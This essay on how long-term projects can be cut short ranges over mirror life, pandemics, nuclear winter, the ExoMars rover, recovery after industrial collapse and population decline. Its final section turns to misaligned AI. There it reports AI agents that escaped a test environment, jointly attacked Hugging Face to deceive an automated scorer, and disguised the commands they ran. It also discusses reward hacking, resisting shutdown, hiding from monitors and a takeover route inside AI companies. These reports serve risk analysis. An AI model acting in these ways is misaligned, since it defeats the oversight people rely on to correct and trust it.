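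The five-premise argument also applies when the project is preventing mirror life, and the window would close when somebody created the first mirror organism. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments cannot wait for warning signs, because there may be few reliable ones and the first organism might already be impossible to contain. It recommends starting slow measures, such as laws and treaties, at once and in parallel. The case for acting now is fairly strong even if the danger is uncertain, since giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice so little. It would be weaker if the rules also stopped work on mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could become long-lasting drugs. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on that research.

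### Whether a pandemic could kill everyone

Natural disease alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. If natural pandemics had carried a one in 100,000 chance of extinction each year, our chance of surviving this long would have been about 5%. This reasoning is imperfect because only survivors can make the calculation, and because our ancestors lived in scattered groups, without air travel to carry infections between them. But they also had no vaccines and didn't know what caused disease.

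An engineered pathogen that spread only between humans would face some of the same obstacles. As people die or hide, each infected person meets fewer others. Some people are usually resistant, and some live on remote islands or aboard submarines. An attacker might try to reach them with repeated releases, but killing the last 1% could be much harder than killing the first 50%.

These obstacles matter less if a pathogen can live in other species or in the environment. A fungus that infects many kinds of amphibian has wiped out whole species of frog, partly because it could persist in hardier hosts after the vulnerable ones had died. Mirror bacteria might persist similarly. People on a remote island could avoid every infected visitor and still be exposed to the bacteria through their soil, animals or crops.

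That makes mirror bacteria a more plausible route to extinction than an exceptionally severe influenza. To cause extinction, though, the bacteria would still have to thrive outside laboratories, overcome nearly all human immune systems and kill people sheltering behind filters with protected food, and each of these steps is uncertain. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts of extinction by disease two years before the warning about mirror life.

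### Nuclear war, smoke and harvests

A pandemic leaves factories standing for survivors to return to, but a nuclear war could destroy a project's buildings and kill its specialists in the same hour. Deputies who live in the same city would therefore add little protection. The war might also destroy electricity grids, ports and the makers of rare components. Surviving governments would spend what they had on food and shelter. They might also refuse to share rockets or reactors with former enemies, since both have military uses, and their citizens might oppose building more of either.

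A nuclear war could harm countries far from the fighting by cooling the climate. Nuclear explosions over a city start fires across a wide area. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the heat carries smoke up many kilometres. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift the soot further, into the stratosphere. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so the soot may stay there for years. It dims the sunlight and cools the land below. Growing seasons shorten, rainfall declines, and harvests fail, even in countries that were not attacked.

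Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues followed this chain as far as deaths from hunger in a *Nature Food* study of 2022. They fed six different quantities of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. Four of the six scenarios cover the range:

| War | Weapons used | Soot reaching the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
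|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

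In every row, hunger threatens many times more people than the explosions kill. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that each feeds as many people as its stocks can sustain. The study left out measures that would save lives, such as switching to hardier crops, as well as the loss of fuel, fertiliser and transport, which would cause more deaths. Even the largest war leaves more than a billion people with food, which fits Ord's view that no known scientific pathway leads from such a war to extinction.

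All these figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, dispute the quantities. In 2018 they simulated the fire after a 15-kiloton explosion in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and they concluded that a war with 100 such weapons was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Robock and two colleagues replied that the simulation used a suburban part of Atlanta, which contains much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city, and that it covered too short a period for a firestorm to develop. Reisner's group ran further simulations with more fuel and kept its conclusion.

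Real fires provide evidence for both sides. A firestorm followed the bombing of Hiroshima, but none developed at Nagasaki. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed mostly in the lower atmosphere, contrary to some predictions. Smoke from the Canadian forest fires of 2017 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further over the following weeks. The Canadian fires support the later part of the chain, in which soot absorbs sunlight and rises, but they don't show how often a burning city would send enough smoke high enough for that to begin.

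Congress asked the US National Academies to examine the question, and their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, appeared in 2025. It found important gaps in knowledge at every stage, from what burns in a modern city to how societies would respond to failed harvests, and recommended that research groups compare their models on shared scenarios. It did not offer new death tolls to replace Xia's, which are best read as estimates of how many people would die if the stated amount of soot rose into the atmosphere. Reisner's result casts most doubt on the estimates for the smallest war and tells us much less about a war in which thousands of larger weapons burned hundreds of cities.

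How much the soot dispute matters to a project depends on where its people and suppliers are. A rocket programme in the United States or Russia could end within hours of a war between them, regardless of how the smoke affected the climate. If Reisner is right, a programme in Brazil might lose only its foreign suppliers. If Xia is right, it would also have to compete with food relief for funding.

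### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries stopped inspecting each other's bases in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. They had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, and it expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

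Its expiry removed a limit without itself adding weapons. But both countries could expand their deployed arsenals before building anything new, by mounting stored warheads on existing missiles. Ord thought in 2024 that arsenals would most likely grow, but that people working on arms control might still make the rise mild rather than steep. A war fought with larger arsenals could also do more harm to the climate, because more warheads could burn more cities.

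### The ExoMars rover

A pandemic and a war have both delayed one Mars project. The *Rosalind Franklin* rover, built to drill for signs of past life, is part of ExoMars, a programme that the European Space Agency (ESA) ran jointly with the Russian agency Roscosmos. Russia was to supply the rocket, most of the landing craft and the small radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm.

In March 2020 the two agencies postponed that summer's launch to 2022. ESA said that the spacecraft's hardware and software needed more tests, and that the epidemic in Europe was disrupting the final preparations, partly because specialists could no longer travel between the partners' sites. The parachutes had failed in high-altitude tests the year before. Covid was therefore only part of the cause, and the launch might have slipped without it.

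The second delay has a clearer cause. By March 2022 the rover was ready for a September launch, but Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and ESA's member states decided that the agency could not carry out the mission with Roscosmos. ESA suspended the cooperation in March and ended it in July. The project lost its partner and the only rocket and landing craft prepared for the flight, although the war had not physically harmed the rover, its builders or its factories.

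ESA kept the rover in storage, and in November 2022 its members agreed to pay for a European lander. NASA later agreed to provide the launch, the braking engines and the heaters. ESA rescheduled the launch for 2028, eight years after the launch that the agencies postponed in 2020. Launch opportunities to Mars came in 2024 and 2026, but the new lander could not be ready for either.

ExoMars survived because only one of its five conditions had failed. Its engineers still had their skills, its sponsors still had money, and a friendly state could supply what Russia had withdrawn. The break did more harm to the Russian side, whose landing platform lost its mission, than to the European side. After a large nuclear war, the skills, the money and the friendly state might all be missing at once.

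### War as a risk factor

Wars can also endanger projects and humanity by making other disasters more likely. In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the term "risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely. He borrows the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from heart disease and cancer, but also ask how many fewer people would die, from any cause, if nobody smoked.

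His example is war between great powers. He compares total existential risk this century with what it would be if such a war were certain not to happen, and has suggested that the difference might be as much as a tenth of the total. He puts the total at about one in six, so ruling out great-power war could lower it from 16.7% to 15%. He attributes only 0.1 percentage points to nuclear war directly, so almost all of the reduction would have to come from lowering the risk of other threats.

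Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three. For Ord's figures to hold, existential risk would have to be 15% without the war and 20% with it:

(2/3 × 15%) + (1/3 × 20%) ≈ 16.7%.

A five-point increase is large but understandable, because governments at war, or preparing for it, may start secret weapons programmes, deploy new technology before testing it properly and stop sharing information about outbreaks. The figures are one philosopher's judgement, and nobody has measured the effect.

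Even the expectation of war could undermine a project such as the effort to prevent mirror life. Kalra and colleagues argue that lasting prevention of mirror life needs the cooperation of all major scientific powers, above all China. They advise American officials to avoid statements that could start a competition, and to renounce mirror life even if they suspect that others are pursuing it. A government that expects war would find that advice hard to follow, because it would fear that its rival was building a weapon.

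A project's chance of survival also depends on how the threats are linked. Suppose that a pandemic and a war each have a 10% chance of happening while the work is under way. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 19% and the chance of both is 1%. If each happens only when the other does, both chances are 10%. Compared with independence, this link makes a project safer if either disaster alone would end it, but ten times as likely to fail if it could recover from one disaster but not from both.

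## Economic collapse and whether civilisation could recover

The *Rosalind Franklin* rover could wait in storage because its sponsors still had money and working factories. Economic trouble can take away either. In a depression, a project loses its budget, but the factories, engineers and universities remain, and work can resume when money returns. In an industrial collapse, the factories close or decay and trade between them stops, so people must rebuild the industry before the project can continue, and if the collapse is unrecoverable, they never do.

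The argument for acting early assumes that a closed window would not reopen in time. That is true after an unrecoverable collapse. After a depression or an industrial collapse, whether it is true depends on how long recovery takes and how long the project can wait.

### The Soviet space shuttle

In 1976 the Soviet government approved a reusable spaceplane to match the American space shuttle. The spaceplane, Buran, flew once, on 15 November 1988, when it circled the Earth twice without a crew and landed itself at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, and the Russian government cancelled the programme in 1993, during a depression in which the country's output fell by around two-fifths. In 2002 the roof of Buran's hangar collapsed, killing eight people and crushing the spacecraft.

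Russia abandoned Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, only partly because of the depression. Soviet planners had wanted a shuttle largely because the Americans had one, and they had few payloads that needed it. Russia kept the parts of its space industry that had other uses. Soyuz capsules continued to carry crews, and an engine derived from those on Buran's rocket later powered the American Atlas V.

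Russia might have been able to revive Buran in 1994 with enough money. By 2010 many of its engineers had retired and the spacecraft was in pieces, so Russia would have had to develop much of it again. A long depression can have the same effect on a single project as an industrial collapse.

### Hoyle's argument that there is only one chance

The astronomer Fred Hoyle (1964), in *Of Men and Galaxies*, argued that intelligent life gets "one chance, and one chance only" on each planet. He was answering people who supposed that another species would take over if humans failed. His reasoning has three steps:

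1. The climb from primitive conditions to high technology needs coal, oil and high-grade metal ores.
2. Humanity has used these up, or soon will.
3. Therefore no later society, however capable, could make the climb again.

About a decade later, in a lecture published as *The Emergence of Intelligence in the Universe*, Hoyle said that devastating crises would surely overtake humanity within a hundred years. If he was right on both points, any project that needs an industrial society has only until about the mid-2070s.

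The argument fails if there is another way up, or if enough of the old resources remain.

### Why heat is harder to replace than electricity

The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell (2015), in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, thinks a recovering society might be able to make electricity, in small quantities at first, by connecting generators to simple windmills and waterwheels. Luisa Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, mentions a traditional windmill that produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year when researchers fitted it with a generator. By her figures, the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year in all forms of energy, so one windmill would supply roughly one person.

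Survivors could also salvage solar panels, but these would gradually lose output. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, reports Dartnell's figure of about 1% a year, which would halve a panel's output in some 70 years. Making replacements requires much the same processes as making computer chips.

Heat is a harder problem. People need a lot of it to smelt metal, melt glass, and make cement and artificial fertiliser, and most of it now comes from coal, gas and oil. Smelting iron also requires carbon, because hot gases from a carbon-rich fuel remove the oxygen from the ore. Charcoal can do this but plain wood can't, according to Penn Museum's *Fuel for the metal worker*.

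Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but Dartnell doubts that they could easily reach the temperatures of a blast furnace, and they work poorly in cloudy places. *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit*, an essay on the blog Do the Math, argues that electric heating is also limited, because a metal coil hot enough to melt steel would itself melt and electric arcs can heat only small volumes. The second point is overstated, since steelmakers already use arcs between graphite electrodes to melt a hundred tonnes or more of scrap at a time. However, this method needs a large and steady power supply, which a recovering society would acquire late.

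The same essay points out that nobody has built a significant dam, nuclear plant, wind turbine or solar panel without relying mostly on fossil energy. This is weak evidence that it can't be done, because builders had no reason to try while coal was cheap.

Charcoal is the most promising substitute for coal. People make it by heating wood with little air, which drives off water and gases and leaves mostly carbon. Brazil already runs blast furnaces on charcoal from fast-growing eucalyptus, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice (woodland that regrows from the stumps after being cut every few years) provides as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Britain dug about 50 million tons of coal in 1850, so replacing it would have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the country. Farmers needed much of the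 same land to feed a growing population.

Coal removed that limit. English ironworks produced 19,000 tons in 1750 and 2.5 million in 1850, according to Pacific Standard's *Peak Wood Forges an Industrial Revolution*. Dartnell expects that industry without coal would begin somewhere with large forests and fast rivers, such as Scandinavia or Canada, and he calls such an industrial revolution "at a minimum, very difficult". It would be easier after a disaster that killed most people, since the survivors would need less farmland, but they would also have fewer workers to spare for mines, furnaces and laboratories.

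Hoyle's first premise is therefore too strong as he stated it. A society without fossil fuels could make iron, glass and electricity. Whether it could make enough of them to become fully industrial is uncertain.

### The coal and metal that remain

The second premise is easier to check, and it is currently false for coal. Rodriguez notes that one American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could reach the coal without advanced machinery. Chan (2009) estimated that the United States has 250 to 320 billion tons of recoverable coal. At Britain's 1850 rate of production, even the lower amount would last 5,000 years.

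These totals overstate how much coal survivors could easily use. Chan's figure includes coal that only modern underground machinery can reach, and survivors in Africa could not easily use a mine in Wyoming. People are also using up the most accessible coal first, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of the book's chapter on collapse by the video channel A Happier World, a surviving population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise if the accessible coal ran out. MacAskill counts this as a further reason to stop burning coal.

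Hoyle's claim about ores is weaker, because mining moves metal without destroying it. A ruined city contains steel, copper and aluminium that are far purer than any ore. Survivors who melted down scrap would still need heat, but they would not have to separate iron from oxygen. They could also salvage tools that are very hard to make. Rodriguez's example is the precision screw, which machine tools need to cut accurately. Craftsmen took 200 to 300 years to perfect the first ones, but a survivor who found one could use it to make many more.

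Some materials would be harder to get. Industry needs sulphur to make sulphuric acid, but miners have taken most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, but they would need to know much more chemistry.

### What survivors would know

In principle, survivors could learn the necessary chemistry from books. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 900,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries.

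People can have instructions for making something and still be unable to make it. The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from raw materials, smelting the ore himself. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, the toaster worked for thirty seconds. Thwaites had a modern education and access to all the world's libraries, but he lacked the network of specialists who normally make each part.

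People have also lost skills despite having examples of the finished product. Rodriguez describes islanders in what is now Vanuatu who forgot how to build seagoing canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans largely lost the Roman skill of building in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. Small groups are especially vulnerable because most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and only a large group is likely to include some who do better. Rodriguez expects books to prevent the worst losses. That is plausible for germ theory and crop rotation, which people can learn by reading, but less so for running a blast furnace, which takes practical skill.

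### Past collapses

Past disasters give some grounds for optimism about recovery. A Happier World recounts that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, yet did little harm to the continent's technological development, and that Europe's population recovered within two centuries. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima killed around 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings, but within days a bank had reopened and some trains were running, and within a decade the population was back to its former level. Rome recovered much more slowly, regaining its ancient peak population only in the 1930s, some 1,400 years after losing it.

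Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many past collapses left most people better off. After the fall of Rome, for example, people were taller and healthier. When a state that taxed and conscripted its subjects disappeared, farmers could keep more of what they grew. But collapse can still set back a long-term project, because a society can lose the ability to build aqueducts even as its people become healthier. After the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell, around 1200 BC, Greeks went without writing for about four centuries.

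None of these cases is a good model for the collapse of a worldwide industrial society. No past collapse killed more than about a fifth of humanity, and all of them were regional. Hiroshima could get help from the rest of Japan, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by almost a thousand years. Most people in those societies could also grow their own food, which few people in rich countries can do today. Kemp himself expects a modern collapse to be much worse than earlier ones, partly because people now depend heavily on systems that would fail together.

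### Estimates of how long recovery would take

Rodriguez made the most explicit estimate, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published in 2022 with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She considered a very severe case, in which survivors lose both industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering.

She expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because people invented it independently in several regions after the last ice age. An industrial revolution has happened only once, and the philosopher Karim Jebari has treated that as a reason to doubt that it would happen again. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* replies that industry spread from Britain within decades, so no other society had time to develop it independently. Some historians also think that Rome and Song China came close to industrialising. Others think that Britain's combination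 of coal, colonies, high wages and scientific culture was very unusual, and a single case cannot settle the disagreement.

Rodriguez therefore started with two estimates of how long an agricultural society would take to industrialise. If the first industrial revolution happened when it should have been expected, the average would be 10,000 years. If it happened unusually early, with only a one-in-ten chance of coming that soon, the average would be about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower the second attempt would be.

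| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All multiplied together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing the two starting points by these speeds gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one. Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for scientific method, and Rodriguez calls her view of these very speculative. If they are excluded, the better case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

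Rodriguez also put the odds of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She calculated these figures as the chance that humanity would avoid natural extinction, for instance by an asteroid, for as long as recovery takes. This assumes that people who survive long enough will eventually recover, so it leaves out the possibility Hoyle feared, in which people survive indefinitely but never industrialise. That could happen if harvests only just fed everyone, so that nobody dared to risk food on a new method and the population stayed too small to produce many inventions. Rodriguez thinks such a trap is unlikely to last.

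By 2022 she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for many thousands of years. She also doubted that there would be enough fuel and ores for repeated recoveries. A society that collapsed again after burning the remaining surface coal would be much closer to the situation Hoyle described, in which civilisation has only one chance.

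Other writers reach similar conclusions with fewer calculations. According to A Happier World's summary, MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it might take centuries. That would leave 80 million people, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines, libraries and perhaps some engineers. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

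### Falling population and stagnating research

A window can also close without a disaster. Women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

The economist Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), examined what this would do to research. In many economic models, living standards rise because people discover ideas that everyone can use, and more people discover more ideas. Suppose that knowledge grows at a rate *g* in proportion to the number of people, and that population shrinks at a rate *η* a year. All the research that future generations will ever do then equals only 1/*η* years of research at today's level. If population falls by 1% a year, that is 100 years' worth. Knowledge never grows beyond

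e^(*g*/*η*)

times its present level. With *g* and *η* both at 1%, the limit is about 2.7 times. It is lower if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If each doubling of knowledge makes further progress eight times as hard, the limit is only about 1.6 times.

With a growing population, the same models produce growth without limit. Jones also found that a society can get stuck on the declining path if it waits too long to adopt policies that would have prevented the decline. The window for adopting those policies would then close without any single event to mark it.

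The economist Robin Hanson expects innovation to slow almost to a halt as population falls. He thinks small religious communities with large families, such as the Amish, would eventually become the majority. World population would then grow again, but the new majority might have no interest in rockets or research. MacAskill, quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), suggests another way stagnation could sustain itself. When science no longer makes people richer, a society has less reason to value critical thinking, and values "favouring hierarchy and conformity" may spread instead.

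Population decline would also make existing projects harder to sustain. At a decline of 1% a year, a population of 8 billion falls to about 3 billion in a century. A Mars town that needed the same number of rockets would have to draw its money and engineers from a little over a third as many people.

There are several reasons to doubt that this window is closing soon:

- Only a small share of people work in research. Tripling that share would offset 110 years of decline at 1% a year.
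- Machines that could do research would weaken the link between population and ideas on which Jones's result depends.
- Birth rates have changed in ways that forecasters did not expect, and governments have decades in which to respond.
- Stagnation does not erase what people already know, so it mainly threatens projects that still need major inventions.

Population decline is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than a war that could happen next year. It still matters for a project that needs two centuries of growing capacity, because its planners cannot assume that later generations will be richer and more numerous.

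### Which projects could wait for recovery

A long recovery would amount to permanent loss if it took longer than the project could wait. The table shows the chance that industry has returned by a given date, using three of Rodriguez's figures as average recovery times. Like her estimate, it assumes that recovery is equally likely in every year.

| Time the project can wait | Average recovery 100 years | Average recovery 3,700 years | Average recovery 33,000 years |
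|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 years | over 99% | 24% | 3% |
| 10,000 years | over 99% | 93% | 26% |

Humanity could still build a telescope on the far side of the Moon after a delay of even 10,000 years, provided that later people want one. Such a delay would, however, be a permanent loss for the people who want to build it now.

A project cannot wait if its subject will disappear. Linguists cannot record a language after its last speaker has died, and conservationists cannot protect a species that hungry survivors have hunted to extinction. Unfinished work on disease is nearly as vulnerable to a collapse. If polio vaccination stopped when only a few cases remained, the virus would spread again, and a later campaign would have to start almost from the beginning. Smallpox eradication would survive a collapse much better, because the disease no longer circulates.

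A Mars refuge built after a collapse would come too late to protect people from that disaster, but it might protect them from the next one. Settlers who want a second home for humanity within the next million years could therefore accept a delay of 3,700 years, but not an unrecoverable collapse.

For projects that aim to control a dangerous technology, collapse may postpone the deadline as well as interrupt the work. A society without modern laboratories could neither make mirror bacteria nor enforce a treaty against them. The window for prevention would reopen as society rebuilt its laboratories, and the outcome would depend partly on whether anyone had preserved the warning about the bacteria.

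## Misaligned AI and the time left to govern it

Survivors of an industrial collapse could try to rebuild unopposed, but a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI system might end a project and then block attempts to restart it, because the people restarting it would compete with the system for energy, factories or control. Preventing this is itself a long-term project with its own window of opportunity, and in 2026 some of the people who build AI warned that they needed more time.

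### From an unintended aim to a lost project

Three things have to happen for misaligned AI to end a project. First, a system acquires an aim that nobody intended. Developers let a modern AI system try many actions, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so they don't write out its aims line by line. If the score doesn't quite match what the developers want, training can strengthen the wrong behaviour. For example, a system that earns points when its programs pass a test may learn to write good programs, or it may learn to tamper with the test, which researchers call reward hacking.

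Second, the system gains enough capability and access to do serious harm. It might need money, computers, machinery, or people who follow its advice. Companies willingly give systems much of this access, since an assistant that can't open files or send messages is less useful.

Third, the system resists correction. It would do so even without a fear of death, because almost any aim is harder to achieve after a shutdown. A system that plans well therefore has a reason to avoid being shut down and to hide whatever might prompt it. Most aims are also easier to achieve with more resources. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) summarises Bostrom's example of a system that pursues its goal by building so many mines and power plants that Earth becomes uninhabitable. Long before that point, a Mars programme would lose its factories and launch sites because the system had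 another use for them.

McAleese also argues that beneficial goals are a tiny subset of all possible goals, so an AI with a random goal would very probably be harmful. This argument has little bearing on real systems, because developers don't choose goals at random but keep the systems that behave well in tests. It remains uncertain whether good behaviour in tests reflects good aims.

In his 2024 talk, Ord saw some grounds for hope in language models because they had absorbed a great deal about human values from the vast amount of human writing they were trained on. He thought the remaining challenge was to make those values guide their behavior. He also pointed out that these models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions), so the classic scenario did not directly apply to them. Companies have since turned them into agents, which removes much of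 that reassurance.

### Why distance may not help

Unlike a pathogen or smoke, a misaligned AI system could look for the people who had escaped it and adapt to what they did to survive. The sceptics in the 2022 tournament may be right that it would ignore remote fishing villages, but a system with the goal of staying in control would have more reason to watch a group that could build computers and spacecraft. A Mars town would be such a group. It would also run on software, and a message from Earth would reach it in 22 minutes at most.

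Misaligned AI is therefore largely a shared hazard, a threat that would destroy a project whether or not the project had begun. Distance would still help against a system with narrower aims or less ability. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A self-sufficient Mars town might survive such an attack with little harm, but one that still needed supplies would depend on how quickly people on Earth repaired their networks.

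### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online, without being instructed to do so. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which the designers suspected might be impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they turned a file-sharing system into a message board and got out of the test environment.

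The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, investigated what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. They were not looking for the test answers, since they had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended.

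Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expected to find a few agents that had escaped independently. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) instead describes large teams working on shared projects, in which some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another.

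Cotra thinks the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. She fears agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and draw later, more capable models into it. As staff delegated more of their work, the operation could gain control of the company and its future systems. At the end of August, she thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. The later steps depend on the company continuing to supply computing power without noticing the operation.

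The breach is strong evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour and that agents can obtain access they were not given. It is weaker evidence that they would resist correction over a long period. Cotra herself says that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and the scorer they were trying to deceive was a program. OpenAI was also running them without the safeguards it uses in public products, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge. Better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented this attack, but they would protect less well against a more capable system that had learned to deceive its monitors.

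Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### The conditions that make control easier now

People who want to bring AI under reliable control currently have three advantages.

Few companies build the most capable AI systems. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate. A government could summon their leaders to a single meeting. But Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that the lead changes regularly and that competitors soon follow any advance. As techniques spread and computing gets cheaper, the number of organisations that have to agree could grow each year.

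The second advantage is that the industry producing the most advanced chips is very concentrated. Making these chips requires printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds. In July 2026 Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that governments could extend restrictions to the few firms that supply crucial chipmaking equipment. This advantage weakens as chips accumulate. Many chips already in use are not tracked, and smugglers have taken an unknown number into China.

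Third, people can still check much of what AI systems do. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and METR and Redwood used this text from about 1,300 agents to work out why they had attacked. Ord considers readable reasoning an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thinks research that gave it up for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done.

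AI can also produce more work than humans can check. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with a proof that originally ran to 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line every two seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. Anthropic has since shortened the proof to 76,000 lines. Length matters less in mathematics because the proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. But nobody knows how to write "this system will not harm us" as a theorem that a computer could check.

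Progress in AI may also outpace the institutions that would have to act. Amodei says that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

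Suppose an international agreement with working inspections takes five years to negotiate and put into effect. Governments could then begin as late as 2033 if dangerous systems arrive in 2038, but they should have begun by 2024 if those systems arrive in 2029.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the difficulty of timing rules for a new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change how the technology develops, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, other industries depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

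Those who want to regulate AI now usually cite the second half of the dilemma. Anthropic's stock market listing is an example of what they fear. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the most ever raised in such a listing. Its shareholders now have an interest in rapid growth, as do the businesses that have built products on its models.

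The first half of the dilemma supports waiting, and Amodei uses it to explain why he once saw little sense in a pause. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Amodei says the question was always what people would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Rules written for those models would probably not have covered 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

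Amodei's argument applies better to laboratory research on AI systems than to diplomacy. Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, having agreed to reduce their bombers, cut the aircraft in half and pulled the halves apart on the runways, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He says people think of such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips in a similar way. In 2023, negotiators could have begun studying how to count and inspect chips without knowing how the models of 2026 would behave.

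Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong. A law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it fits that advice, as does a duty to report incidents. The advice is harder to apply to AI itself, because people could not learn from an irreversible takeover the way a company can learn from an escape like the one in July.

### Appeals and delays since September 2026

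On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He believed "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study how to align AI systems with human intentions. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

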